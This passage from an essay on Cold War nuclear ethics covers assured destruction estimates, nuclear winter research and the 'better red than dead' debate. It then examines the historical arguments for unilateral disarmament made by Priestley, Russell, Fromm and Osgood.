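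Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, explained the reasoning with Wayne Smith in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They estimated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union as it would be in 1972:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
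| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |

Doubling the force from 400 to 800 warheads would kill another 22 million people but destroy only another 1 percent of Soviet industry, because the first warheads would already have hit the largest cities. McNamara could use this calculation to refuse the Air Force, which had asked for as many as 3,000 Minuteman missiles and got 1,000. It was a good argument against buying more weapons but much weaker evidence about what would deter the Soviet government. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged that the thresholds rested on judgement.

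McNamara's reaction to the Cuban crisis suggests that he had set them far too high. Shapley writes that during the crisis he privately decided that one Soviet warhead on one American city would be unacceptable. If Soviet leaders felt the same way, a small fraction of the American force would have deterred them. Defenders of the higher figures could answer that a government should plan for an opponent more ruthless than itself, and for some of its own missiles to fail.

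Assured destruction was also a minimum level of damage, used more as a standard for buying weapons than as a plan for using them. The Office of Technology Assessment thought an all-out attack would probably do far more damage, killing tens of millions of people in the first weeks and millions or tens of millions more in the following months and years. The highest estimates it collected were that a Soviet attack on population as well as military and economic targets would kill 60 to 88 percent of Americans if they stayed where they were.

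### Was it wrong to count?

The mathematician James Newman reviewed Kahn's book in *Scientific American* in March 1961 and called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn offered the magazine an article in reply, but the editor declined, saying that it was more profitable to think about the thinkable. Kahn drew the title of his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, from this refusal.

In the book's opening chapters, published separately as *In Defense of Thinking*, Kahn (1962) argued that critics had transferred their horror of nuclear war to the people who described it. To people who complained of the "icy rationality" of institutes such as RAND, he wanted to reply, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" He wrote that surgeons do not stop to deplore each tumour, and that patients are better off for it. He also argued that a president might one day have to choose between surrender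 and war, whether or not anyone had studied the choice beforehand.

In a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, Kahn also defended quantitative measures as the only way to communicate "even intuitive notions with any accuracy". A listener cannot tell whether a person who calls a loss "unacceptable" means a hundred thousand deaths or a hundred million. Kahn admitted that numbers gave a false air of certainty and said he had tried to offset it with words like "might" and "about".

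This is a better reply to Newman than to later critics. Kahn complained in 1962 that hardly anyone had attacked his methods, but two scholars did so within four years. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who had worked on game theory himself, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists were assigning probabilities to events that had never happened and values to outcomes that nobody could measure on a single scale. The calculations looked rigorous, but their inputs were guesses that already contained the moral decision. The political scientist Philip Green objected in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that Kahn's conclusions about civil defence depended on optimistic assumptions about warning, shelter and public order. Readers who could not check those assumptions would mistake a political preference for a technical result.

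In *Closed System*, a review of Kahn for *New Left Review*, Shuttleworth made Green's point by joking that a nuclear war on earth would kill very few people if everyone moved to the moon first. Kahn had shown that casualties depend on preparation, but not that any government could prepare in time against an enemy who could see the preparations and aim accordingly.

Leaders might also stop making rational choices once bombs began to fall, and Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticises Kahn's later work on escalation for relying on such choices. Kahn had anticipated the objection. He wrote that an engineer can design a safe asylum without assuming that the inmates are sane, and that analysts could allow for irrational leaders in the same way. But analysts had never seen a government fight a nuclear war, so they lacked the kind of evidence about leaders that the engineer has about inmates.

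Kahn was right that refusing to count deaths does not remove the choice. A government that promises to defend an ally with nuclear weapons has accepted that the defense is worth some number of deaths, even if nobody has written the number down. But Kahn's figures could not show what that number should be, as Rapoport and Green rightly argued. The figures were most useful for finding out what people had failed to consider. When Kahn's friends were asked about Europe, for example, they changed their minds within fifteen minutes.

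### What the counts left out

The official estimates omitted much of the damage from fire. Frank Shelton, a Defense Department physicist, warned the same congressional committee in 1959 that people had become so focused on fallout that they were overlooking other effects. A ten-megaton bomb would flatten brick apartment houses out to 7 miles, but on a clear day it could ignite light kindling out to 25 miles, an area about thirteen times as large. Planners nevertheless calculated damage mainly from blast, because they thought fire was too unpredictable. The sociologist Lynn Eden argued in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that the military had spent decades learning to predict blast damage but had never made the same effort with fire.

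The calculations took least account of people in countries that had no part in the conflict, though Kahn did consider them. He warned against threatening neutral countries with near annihilation and guessed that two-thirds of the world's inhabitants did "not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world".

Officials were beginning to ask how nuclear war would affect the whole planet. A declassified paper published by the National Security Archive records that the president and Congress asked for judgements about how many nuclear explosions the world could tolerate. By March 1962 McNamara and Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, had been discussing research on the environmental impact of nuclear war (National Security Archive, 2017).

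At the time, most people who feared human extinction thought radioactive fallout would cause it. Shelton's figures did not support that fear. He expected worldwide fallout from the attack the committee was considering to give a genetic dose of about one rem. An unsheltered person close downwind of a large bomb could receive a lethal 700 rem in two days. Worldwide fallout would cause cancers and birth defects for generations, but it would not kill everyone.

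### Nuclear winter

Scientists identified a more serious global danger two decades later. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and blocks sunlight for months or years. Crops fail far from the war. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a model of a 5,000-megaton war in which inland temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. In the same issue of *Science*, Paul Ehrlich and a group of biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

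The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without oceans to supply warmth or winds to spread the smoke unevenly. When Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, the cooling was much milder and shorter. In 1986 they judged the most apocalyptic conclusions extremely improbable, though they still expected serious harm to agriculture. Kuwait's oil well fires in 1991 further damaged the theory's reputation. Sagan had warned that their smoke might disrupt the climate of South Asia, but most of it stayed too low to do so.

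Better climate models brought back the large estimates. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot and found that sunlight heated the smoke, making it rise higher and prolonging the cooling to about a decade. The average global temperature in the simulation fell by 7 to 8 °C, more than the difference between the last ice age and the present.

In 2022, Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated how such cooling would affect food supplies. They fed the output of a climate model into models of major crops and fisheries, then compared the calories available in each country with what its people needed. They found that most deaths would occur in countries that had not been bombed. For a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons, they estimated 360 million direct deaths and more than 5 billion from famine. A war between India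 and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion people in their largest scenario and about 255 million in their smallest.

Those totals assume that international food trade stops and that people adapt only in limited ways, for example by eating grain now fed to livestock. Grain shipped from a less affected country such as Australia could save many lives. The totals also leave out factors that would add deaths, such as the loss of fuel and fertiliser, or fighting over food.

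The larger dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fire from one small nuclear weapon and found that little smoke rose that high. When they scaled the result up to a hundred such weapons, the smoke caused no lasting global cooling. Robock's group replied that Reisner had modelled a suburb with too little to burn and stopped the simulation too soon. A team at Lawrence Livermore then found in 2020 that the result depended heavily on how much fuel each city contained. These studies don't settle what thousands of larger weapons would do, because nobody knows how many would hit cities or how many of the fires would become firestorms.

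In 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the environmental effects of nuclear war at the request of Congress. Their committee traced these effects from targets and fuel through fire, smoke and climate to food supplies and society, and found large gaps in knowledge. It gave no death toll of its own, and called for research groups to run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results.

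Nuclear war would have been a catastrophe but was unlikely to cause human extinction. Even in Xia's worst case, more than a billion people survive, and no published model shows how the cold and famine would kill them all, including those in the less affected parts of the Southern Hemisphere. Extinction still can't be ruled out for a Cold War exchange, because the two superpowers together had more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, many times the number in Xia's scenario, although cities contain only so much fuel and a second bomb on a burned city would add little soot. If the higher soot estimates are right, the famine would have killed many times more people than the 600 million in Ellsberg's account, and nobody who approved the 1961 plan could have known this.

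## Would human extinction have been worse than Soviet rule?

Nuclear war probably would not have killed everyone, but many people in the 1950s thought it might, and they argued over whether Soviet rule could be bad enough to justify the risk.

### The slogans

The argument became famous through two slogans. The etymology site Word Histories, in *‘better red than dead’*, found its earliest example of "better red than dead" in an Ohio newspaper, the *Akron Beacon Journal*, of 7 July 1958. The newspaper was describing West German socialists' campaign in a state election, held soon after the West German government decided to accept tactical atomic weapons. Many people credited the phrase to Bertrand Russell, but in *Has Man a Future?* (1961) he attributed it to "West German friends of peace". Both sources suggest that the phrase may have started in West Germany, though neither is a German text.

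"Better dead than red" first appeared as a joke. In 1930 *The Nation* mocked a manufacturer who held prayers in his factory and screened applicants for dangerous ideas, and suggested the phrase as an epitaph for workers who starved. The next example is from September 1959, when a woman said it at a Chicago rally against Khrushchev's visit to America. Some writers trace it to a Nazi slogan, but the *Oxford English Dictionary* found no evidence that the German version came first.

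### One person, one country or everyone

Someone who said "better dead than red" might have meant that they would rather die than live under Communism, that their country should accept destruction rather than surrender, or that the human race should end rather than live under Soviet rule. People can make the first choice for themselves. A government that chooses destruction for its country also chooses it for citizens who would rather live, and after the hydrogen bomb it might be choosing for people in other countries too. Human extinction would also leave nobody to enjoy the freedom that others died for.

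Irving Kristol, the American co-editor of the London magazine *Encounter*, treated these choices as one in April 1958. In *The Question of the Bomb*, Kristol (1958) argued that people killed by a hydrogen bomb would be no more dead than people killed in earlier wars, and that the question had always been whether the values people died for were worth dying for. He also asked "whether it is ever possible that no world should be preferable to some worlds."

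Kristol was right that each victim of an H-bomb would be as dead as a soldier killed in an earlier war. But most of those soldiers expected other people to live on, and that expectation was often their reason for fighting. One reader replied in The Spectator (1958), which had published Kristol's article, that choosing to die for one's values is different from choosing that others should die for them. *The Quick and the Dead*, published in Worldview, an American journal of ethics and foreign affairs, made the same objection, arguing that a man may choose death for himself, but only for the sake of life for others. An earlier Worldview editorial, *To the Summit—Reluctantly*, credits the political theorist Hannah Arendt with observing that nobody can choose between liberty and death for the whole human race.

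Others thought the old principle still held. An article in the American evangelical magazine Christianity Today (1958) defended "Give me liberty or give me death!" and said nothing could be more cruel to posterity than accepting a Communist world. Another of Kristol's critics in The Spectator also appealed to the long run, but thought it monstrous to abandon a million years of human effort over "a relatively ephemeral political quarrel". The two writers disagreed about how long Communism would last, and much of the argument about extinction depended on that question.

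### Russell and Hook

Sidney Hook, a New York philosopher and former Marxist, began the best-known exchange with "A Foreign Policy for Survival", published in the anti-Communist weekly *The New Leader* on 7 April 1958. Three days later, S. M. Levitas of the magazine wrote to Russell about it, according to *Record Detail for 6733* (2004), an entry in BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's letters. Russell replied twice that spring and summer, and Hook answered both times.

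Russell wrote that if the only alternatives left were Communist domination and human extinction, domination was "the lesser of two evils", although ten years earlier he had called submission to the Soviet Union unthinkable. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, he explains his reasoning that we can't know the future, and that it might be "immensely better than the past" as long as people survived. His example was the Mongol Empire, where he considered Genghis Khan's rule horrible but Kublai Khan's, only a generation later, admirable.

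This example is weaker than it sounds, because Kublai, Genghis's grandson, came to power 33 years after Genghis died, and his own conquest of southern China killed a great many people. Russell admitted that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples. He argued instead that any chance of a better world depends on hope, and conceded that this "was not a logical argument". But he conceded more than he needed to. To prefer survival, he needed only a reasonable chance that a tyranny would soften or fall, and the fact that some tyrannies lasted does not show that there was no such chance.

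The *Autobiography* also attributes to Hook the view that human extinction would be better than Russian rule of the world. Hook stated his position differently in *The Cold War and the West*, a 1962 *Partisan Review* symposium. Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, since it was currently avoiding both. He thought the Communists did not want war, because they expected to triumph without one, and would start one only if they were sure of an easy victory. They also doubted the loyalty of their own people and of the nations they held captive. He concluded that there would be no all-out war while the West had the strength and the will to resist. Campaigners for unilateral disarmament, he argued, made war more likely by encouraging Khrushchev to expect no resistance, and the West might end up "both Red and Dead".

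Most of Hook's case in 1962 was therefore a prediction that readiness to fight would prevent both disasters. If he was right, nobody would have to choose between them. He also thought it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life.

The rest was about values. Hook imagined the people who had died fighting Hitler asking why anyone had expected them to die resisting evils that others now found tolerable. He argued that people who want survival on any terms cannot care whether a war is just. He conceded that those who fought Hitler had expected the free world to survive, but he thought they would have had no reason to fight if they had known the survivors would later surrender to another tyranny.

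Hook's prediction depended partly on these values, because an enemy has little reason to believe a threat from people who would give up anything to stay alive. But a government can be ready to resist without thinking extinction better than defeat, as long as it accepts some risk of catastrophe. People who drive to work accept some risk of death without wanting to die. Russell's summary in the *Autobiography* omits this difference between accepting a risk of catastrophe and preferring extinction to defeat.

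Another contributor to the same symposium, *The Cold War and the West*, also criticized Hook's comparison with the war against Hitler. The contributor argued that people who fought against hopeless odds had at least met their killers with courage, but that the language of courage and cowardice had no relevance to "the mechanical obliteration of millions in a few seconds". The contributor added that using it made nuclear war easier to accept.

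Russell attributed the same preference for extinction to Eleanor Roosevelt, the former First Lady. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* (1969), he recalls a BBC discussion of nuclear weapons with Roosevelt and two British politicians, Lord Boothby and Hugh Gaitskell. He was horrified to hear her say that it would be better, and that she would prefer, for the human race to be destroyed than to succumb to Communism. At first he thought he had misheard, but the next morning's newspapers confirmed it for him.

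The newspapers make it less likely that Russell misheard Roosevelt, but he published a paraphrase years later, and the exact words matter. Someone who says "I would rather die than live under Communism" is talking about their own life, but in a quick television discussion this could easily sound like a judgement about everyone's. Without Roosevelt's own words, Russell's account is weak evidence that she had considered human extinction and preferred it to Communist rule.

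### A life worth living

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers openly treated the two disasters as comparable. In a 1958 book, translated as *The Future of Mankind*, he argued that the atomic bomb threatened to destroy human life and that total rule, meaning government control of thought and private life as well as politics, threatened to destroy what makes life worth living. If total rule succeeded completely, people would stay alive but could no longer think for themselves, speak truthfully or act freely. Jaspers did not want a nuclear war, and hoped that a moral change in individuals would spare humanity the choice. But he would not agree in advance that survival must always come first.

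Günther Anders, a German philosopher and a leading campaigner against the bomb, thought the comparison was a mistake. He had argued in Dissent's *Reflections on the H Bomb* that the power to reduce everything to nothing had become the one thing modern people regard as infinite. In *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1962) he attacked the view that only the threat of total destruction could counter the totalitarian threat, which he attributed to Jaspers and to the West German defence minister Franz Josef Strauss. He replied that political systems change, as the Soviet system was already doing, while a nuclear war would end any possibility of change. He also thought that the nuclear threat was itself totalitarian, because it subjected everyone on earth to blackmail and left them nowhere to escape.

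Anders's first reply is the better one. A person under a nuclear threat can still publish books and vote, unlike a person under total rule as Jaspers described it. But if such rule ends after fifty years, later generations can recover what their grandparents lost, which is impossible after extinction. The Soviet Union of 1958 was also less extreme than the rule Jaspers described. Boris Pasternak had written *Doctor Zhivago* there, although the authorities banned it and forced him to decline the Nobel Prize.

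### Future generations

In the 1980s several writers thought the earlier debate had paid too little attention to people not yet born. The American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, called extinction a "second death". The first is each person's own death, and the second is the loss of all the generations that would have followed. Schell accepted that scientists could not say whether a nuclear war would cause extinction, but he argued that the possibility was enough because humanity would have no second chance if it happened.

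Schell went too far when he treated possible extinction as morally equivalent to certain extinction. If any chance of extinction ruled out a policy, governments could hardly do anything, since disarmament might also lead to war.

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. He thought that the difference between killing 99% and killing everybody was very much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, though he expected most people to say the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the earth may remain habitable for another billion years. If 1% survived, their descendants could still have nearly all of that future, which would be lost if everybody died.

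In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), Jefferson McMahan applied this kind of reasoning to Soviet domination. He pointed out that asking whether it was better to be red or dead could mean asking about one's own life or about one's country. He thought even the question about one's country was too narrow, because it left out people elsewhere and people not yet born. He therefore argued that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for three groups: future generations (premise 1a), Americans and their allies (1b), and everyone else alive (1c).

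McMahan's argument about Americans and their allies began with the expectation that a nuclear war would kill most of them. He thought most people in the West would find life under Soviet domination worth living, as most people already living under it did. The survivors of a war would probably not be free either, because any government that emerged afterward would have to be authoritarian.

McMahan then considered people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule. He argued that they could still choose death under Soviet domination, whereas a nuclear war would also kill people who wanted to live. Anyone who prefers war out of respect for liberty therefore overrides the choices of everyone who disagrees.

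This is a good answer to someone who speaks only for themselves. It is less convincing to a parent who fears what Soviet rule would do to their children, because the parent's suicide would leave the children living under it. McMahan was also judging by the Soviet bloc of the 1980s, but under a ruler like Stalin, many people would have died without choosing to.

McMahan observed that a nuclear war could kill most people in neutral states or leave those states with repressive governments. He also thought that life under Soviet domination might be no worse than many people's lives already were. He asked whether a reader would rather be a dissident in Communist Poland or in Iran under the Shah, an American ally. That comparison makes Soviet rule look less exceptional for countries already under harsh governments, but it is of little help in judging what Western Europe had to lose.

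McMahan focused mostly on future generations, because of an objection that seems to favour risking extinction. People born under Soviet rule would suffer from it, but people who are never born cannot suffer from missing out on life. So we might seem to owe future people freedom but not existence.

McMahan replied with an argument from Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met, who married and when they had children, so within a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives were worth living, domination would not have made them worse off. Our reason for wanting future people to be free must therefore be that a free world is better, even though it is not better for those particular people. McMahan thought that if we judge outcomes impersonally like this, the existence of people with lives worth living must matter more than their avoiding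 Soviet rule.

McMahan also argued that we have some moral reason to create happy people. It is wrong to create someone whose life will be nothing but misery, because that harms the person. If so, creating a happy person benefits them, and we have some reason to benefit people. A critic could answer that if we don't create the happy person, nobody exists to complain. But by the same reasoning, once Soviet domination had changed who was born, nobody could complain of it either, because the people living under it would not otherwise have existed.

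This argument awkwardly implies that if extinction is bad only because it prevents happy lives, failing to double the future population by settling a second planet might be just as bad. McMahan avoided this conclusion by arguing that extinction would also end the development of human culture and take away much of the meaning of what people now do, since they rely on later generations to continue it.

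McMahan went on to argue for giving up nuclear weapons, which also required him to judge how likely each disaster was. He supported his ranking of the two disasters partly by saying that Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever".

### Would domination have been permanent?

In October 1945, ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell gave a reason to fear lasting tyranny. His essay "You and the Atom Bomb", in the British weekly *Tribune*, argued that cheap weapons such as rifles help ordinary people resist their rulers, while expensive ones strengthen large states. Atomic bombs appeared to be very expensive, so two or three huge states might acquire them, agree never to use them on each other, and rule over people who could no longer revolt. Orwell thought such states might be as "horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

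Orwell expected several rival empires, not a Soviet world government, and his argument gave Western citizens a reason to fear their own governments too. He was thinking mainly about armed revolt, but a dictatorship can also end when its leaders quarrel, lose confidence or decide to reform.

Hook argued more directly that Soviet world rule would last. He wrote that earlier resistance movements had relied on countries that were still free or still hostile to the occupier, and that after a Soviet victory there would be none. A Communist dictatorship also organises fake resistance groups to find and destroy real ones. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any community that refused to hand over its resisters. The people who had advised the West to disarm would then have the same reason to advise the resisters to surrender.

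Jaspers had made a similar argument in *The Origin and Goal of History* (1949), noting that Germany and Italy had needed outside armies to free them from dictatorship. But Hook also hoped that people in the Communist world would eventually win their own freedom, encouraged by a free society beyond the Soviet border. These views are consistent because his hope depended on a free outside world, which would no longer exist if the Soviets dominated the whole world. For the same reason, we cannot infer from the end of Soviet rule in 1991 how long a Soviet world government would have lasted.

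Invented numbers can show how much depends on permanence. Suppose that humanity has another 1,000 centuries and that each century of freedom is worth 10. A century under domination might be worth 1, if most lives are still worth living, or −1, if life is worse than not existing. The total value of the future would then be:

| Outcome | If a century of domination is worth 1 | If a century of domination is worth −1 |
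|---|---|---|
| Freedom throughout | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One century of domination, then freedom | 9,991 | 9,989 |
| Permanent domination | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

Extinction is better than domination only if domination is permanent and life under it is worse than not existing. Even if life under permanent domination would be worse than not existing, a person should prefer extinction only if they were more than about 91% confident that the domination would last. Russell's appeal to an unknown future is therefore stronger than he realised. He only had to show that nobody could be nearly certain that Soviet rule would never improve, not that tyrannies usually improve.

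Permanence matters even to someone who thinks life under Soviet rule would be worth living. In the middle column, extinction loses 10,000 and a century of domination loses 9, so extinction is more than 1,100 times as bad. Permanent domination loses 9,000, which makes extinction only about 1.1 times as bad. Accepting a large risk of Soviet rule to remove a tiny risk of extinction would therefore make sense only to someone who expected that rule to end.

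Parfit's comparison can even count in Hook's favour, because a nuclear war would probably have left survivors. If they needed five centuries to rebuild a free civilisation, and those centuries were worth nothing, the war would lose 50, compared with 9,000 for permanent domination. This calculation leaves out the special wrong of killing billions of people, and nobody knows whether the survivors would have recovered or become free. But someone who cares mainly about the distant future cannot assume that nuclear war would have been the worse disaster. They also have to ask how likely the war was to end humanity's future, and how likely Soviet rule was to be permanent.

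## What was the case for giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally?

In the late 1950s many people in Britain, and a smaller number in the United States, called for unilateral disarmament. The phrase could mean any of four proposals, which carried very different risks of Soviet domination.

| Proposal | What would still deter a Soviet attack |
|---|---|
| British renunciation: Britain gives up its own bomb but stays in NATO | American nuclear weapons, as before |
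| British neutrality: Britain also closes American bases and leaves NATO | American nuclear weapons for the rest of Western Europe, but only conventional forces for Britain |
| American disarmament | Conventional forces and the difficulty of ruling a hostile population |
| Small first steps: America makes limited concessions and invites a response | Nearly the whole American arsenal |

British renunciation would hardly have changed the military balance, because Britain had only a small fraction of the West's nuclear weapons, whereas American disarmament would have left the Soviet Union as the only major nuclear power. Critics often attacked British renunciation with arguments that worked only against American disarmament. Supporters sometimes moved from advocating renunciation to advocating neutrality without giving reasons for neutrality.

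### Priestley and the British campaign

In October 1957 Aneurin Bevan, Labour's foreign affairs spokesman and a hero of the party's left, told the party conference that renouncing the bomb would be "an emotional spasm". The novelist Priestley (1957) replied in *Britain and the nuclear bombs* that Britain should announce as soon as possible that it rejected nuclear warfare in all circumstances. He added that this was not pacifism, because Britain could strengthen its ordinary defences.

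Priestley thought the self-described realists who defended deterrence were staking everything on the assumption that frightened men working in secret would always behave reasonably. "Three glasses too many of vodka or bourbon-on-the-rocks" might be enough to start a war, he wrote. He did not expect a stable stalemate either, since each "ultimate weapon" had soon been replaced by another. He also thought Britain was the country least suited to the contest, because it was small and crowded, while the Soviet Union had vast spaces and rulers who disregarded losses. The cost of keeping up, he warned, might bankrupt the welfare state.

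Bevan had warned that if Britain gave up the bomb, smaller countries would have to shelter behind either America or Russia. Priestley answered that this had already happened, and that few countries seemed to look to Britain for nuclear protection. He argued that a country that could make hydrogen bombs but chose not to would at least offer them an alternative.

Priestley admitted that Britain would lose bargaining power, anger its allies and have "no deterrent to a nuclear threat". But he expected the American air force to take over the Soviet targets assigned to British bombers. Because American bombers would still have threatened the Soviet Union, his plan was safer than he made it sound and less of a break with deterrence.

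The best argument for a British bomb, according to The Spectator (1958), was that the Russians might stir up trouble in Europe if they thought America would be reluctant to intervene, and would be less sure of getting away with it if Britain controlled its own bomb. But the British force would have to be able to survive a Soviet attack, and Wohlstetter had warned that the conditions for deterrence were especially hard to meet for forces close to the enemy, whether American or allied. He meant this as a reason to work harder at deterrence, though a British disarmer could reasonably conclude that bombers a few hours from Soviet airfields were more likely to attract an attack than to prevent one.

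Priestley's weakest point was his hope that other countries would follow Britain's example. He gave no reason why they should. France was already working on a bomb, largely to avoid depending on its allies, and it would still have had that motive if Britain had given up its weapons.

In *To the Editor of the "New Statesman"*, a letter published a week later, Russell (1957) said he was in "almost complete agreement" with Priestley. So many other readers wrote in support, according to the editorial note to Russell's letter, that the magazine's editor, Kingsley Martin, held a meeting on 10 December to discuss a national campaign. According to McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off*, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began on 17 February 1958 before overflowing crowds at Central Hall, Westminster, with Russell as president and Canon John Collins as chairman. New Statesman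 (2014) judged Priestley's article the most influential the magazine had ever published.

### Russell and the game of Chicken

Russell had come to this position slowly. In an unpublished note of December 1955, quoted by Bone in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, he wrote that the world owed "the preservation of peace" to nuclear weapons on both sides. He also refused to sign a Communist-backed appeal to ban the bomb. He argued that destroying existing weapons would not keep nuclear weapons out of the next war, because governments would build more once the fighting began.

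By 1959, in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, Russell wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. He also proposed an end to nuclear tests, a demilitarised zone in Central Europe and an international committee to reconcile the two blocs. The book's most lasting contribution was to compare "brinkmanship", the readiness of statesmen to risk war rather than back down, to the game of Chicken. In that game, two drivers speed towards each other along the middle of a road, and the first to swerve loses face. Russell thought statesmen were playing the same game with hundreds of millions of lives at risk.

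Lackey could find no earlier use of the comparison in the major works on nuclear strategy. He sets out the game with each player's outcomes ranked from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), A's ranking first:

| | B holds firm | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds firm** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A swerves** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to swerve, A does best by holding firm. B can reason the same way about A, and if both hold firm, they crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 1, a mutual swerve 0, losing face −1 and war −100. If q is the chance that the rival holds firm, holding firm is worth (1 − q) − 100q and swerving is worth −q, so holding firm is better whenever q is below 1%. A government that is 99.5% sure its rival will back down can therefore rationally risk a catastrophe a hundred times worse than losing face. If fifty crises each carried a 1% chance of war, the chance of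 at least one war would be about 40%. This is why Russell expected the game to end badly "sooner or later".

The comparison with chicken is a good argument against brinkmanship but a poor one for disarming alone. Lackey points out that if one player is known to recognize that holding firm is foolish, the other has a reason to hold firm. A country that announces it will always swerve avoids the crash but loses every confrontation. Russell could accept that for Britain because America would still have nuclear weapons, but anyone who wanted America to disarm could not give the same reply.

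Lackey's main criticism is that Russell never considered whether nuclear arsenals might make war less likely. In 1959 the United States was already building missile submarines that could hide at sea, and once both sides had a second-strike capability in the late 1960s, open nuclear threats became rarer. Lackey therefore thinks the book is irrelevant to the nuclear problems of his own day. That goes too far, because two governments that can both retaliate may still each expect the other to back down.

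### Could America disarm?

Lackey reads Russell's book as calling only for Britain to disarm, but a few Americans went further. W. H. Ferry, a former newspaperman and public relations consultant, called for unilateral disarmament in a letter to a Californian newspaper in January 1960, and a Quaker organisation later published his case as a pamphlet. The German-born psychoanalyst Erich Fromm made a fuller argument in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American scholarly journal *Daedalus*. Fromm conceded that neither superpower would soon disarm completely, but he thought working through the idea might free people from habits of thought that kept the arms race going.

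Fromm thought the arms race would be disastrous even if deterrence worked, because people who live for years under threat of annihilation become callous and lose the values they meant to defend. But he expected deterrence to fail. He argued that the main motive for nuclear war was each side's fear that the other would attack, and even Herman Kahn had written that the superpowers had little else to quarrel about. If one side disarmed, the other would no longer have that motive.

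Fromm argued that the Soviet Union would have little reason to conquer the West, even if unilateral disarmament left it free to do so. It would gain more from a two or three percent rise in productivity than from any conquest, he thought, and under Stalin and Khrushchev it had become a conservative state that used revolutionary slogans. Occupying Western Europe or America would also be dangerous for Soviet rulers, who would have to turn tanks on protesting workers and might set off revolts in their own empire. He accepted that they might exploit their superiority in Asia and Africa, but doubted that America would start a nuclear war to stop them.

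Fromm accused his opponents of reasoning like paranoiacs, who treat whatever is possible as likely. He admitted that all his assumptions about the Soviet Union might be wrong, but he thought it more likely that a continued arms race would destroy civilisation. He gave no figures for either probability. His psychological argument explained why people exaggerate threats better than it showed that the Soviet threat was small.

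The Hungarian uprising four years earlier, in 1956, had already tested part of Fromm's argument. Soviet tanks crushed the uprising, including the workers' councils, and the Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe. Fromm could have answered that a government will accept greater losses to keep what it has than to gain something new. But the Soviet leaders had shown that they could use tanks against workers and stay in power.

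Fromm also said little about nuclear blackmail, which does not require an occupation. A government with the only large nuclear arsenal could demand that another country change its leaders, close its newspapers or hand over part of its output. In the same issue of Daedalus, the mathematician Donald Brennan distinguished physical survival from political survival and the survival of a standard of living. He thought complete disarmament might secure physical survival but was unlikely to secure the other two. Jerome Wiesner, the issue's editorial chairman, agreed that the arms race was making America less safe but doubted that the West could safely end it by acting alone.

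Stephen King-Hall, a retired British naval officer and former member of parliament, had tried to address the danger of conquest in *Defence in the Nuclear Age* (1958). King-Hall, who was not a pacifist, argued that defence was meant to protect a way of life, which a nuclear war would destroy along with the territory. He wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons and prepare its people to resist an occupier without violence, by refusing the cooperation that any government needs. Fromm described this as a policy of courage and cited Indian resistance to the British and Norwegian resistance to the Nazis.

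Norway is the more useful example, because the occupier was ruthless. In 1942 most Norwegian teachers refused to join a Nazi teachers' organisation, and the authorities arrested about a thousand of them before giving way. But the occupation ended only when Germany lost the war. Russell had argued in 1915 that a population trained in passive resistance would leave a conqueror with little worth taking, but by 1940 he no longer believed this would work against the Nazis. Lackey revives the argument in a more defensible form. A country without nuclear weapons can still have an army, so a conqueror would face armed as well as passive resistance and might decide that conquest was not worth it.

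Neither kind of resistance could stop a missile, so a disarmed country could still be blackmailed. The best reply was that a ruler who wants a country's factories and taxpayers has little to gain by destroying them, but he could destroy one city to frighten the rest. If America still had the bomb, it might retaliate, so blackmail is a much stronger objection to American disarmament than to Priestley's proposal.

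### Osgood's arms race in reverse

The American psychologist Charles Osgood wanted to reduce the danger of war without giving up deterrence. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he called his method "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a student disarmament group that each superpower had learned to respond to the other's military moves, so one of them might be able to start the same pattern in reverse.

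Combining the conditions that Fromm quotes in Daedalus with the rules that Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints from Osgood's book, the method runs as follows:

1. The government announces publicly that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps. It invites the other side to respond in some form but does not make the first step depend on a promise to do so.
2. It takes a step that costs it some military advantage without crippling it. The rival must be able to see that the step makes it safer, and must have an obvious way to respond. Fromm suggested stopping nuclear tests, withdrawing some troops or closing a base.
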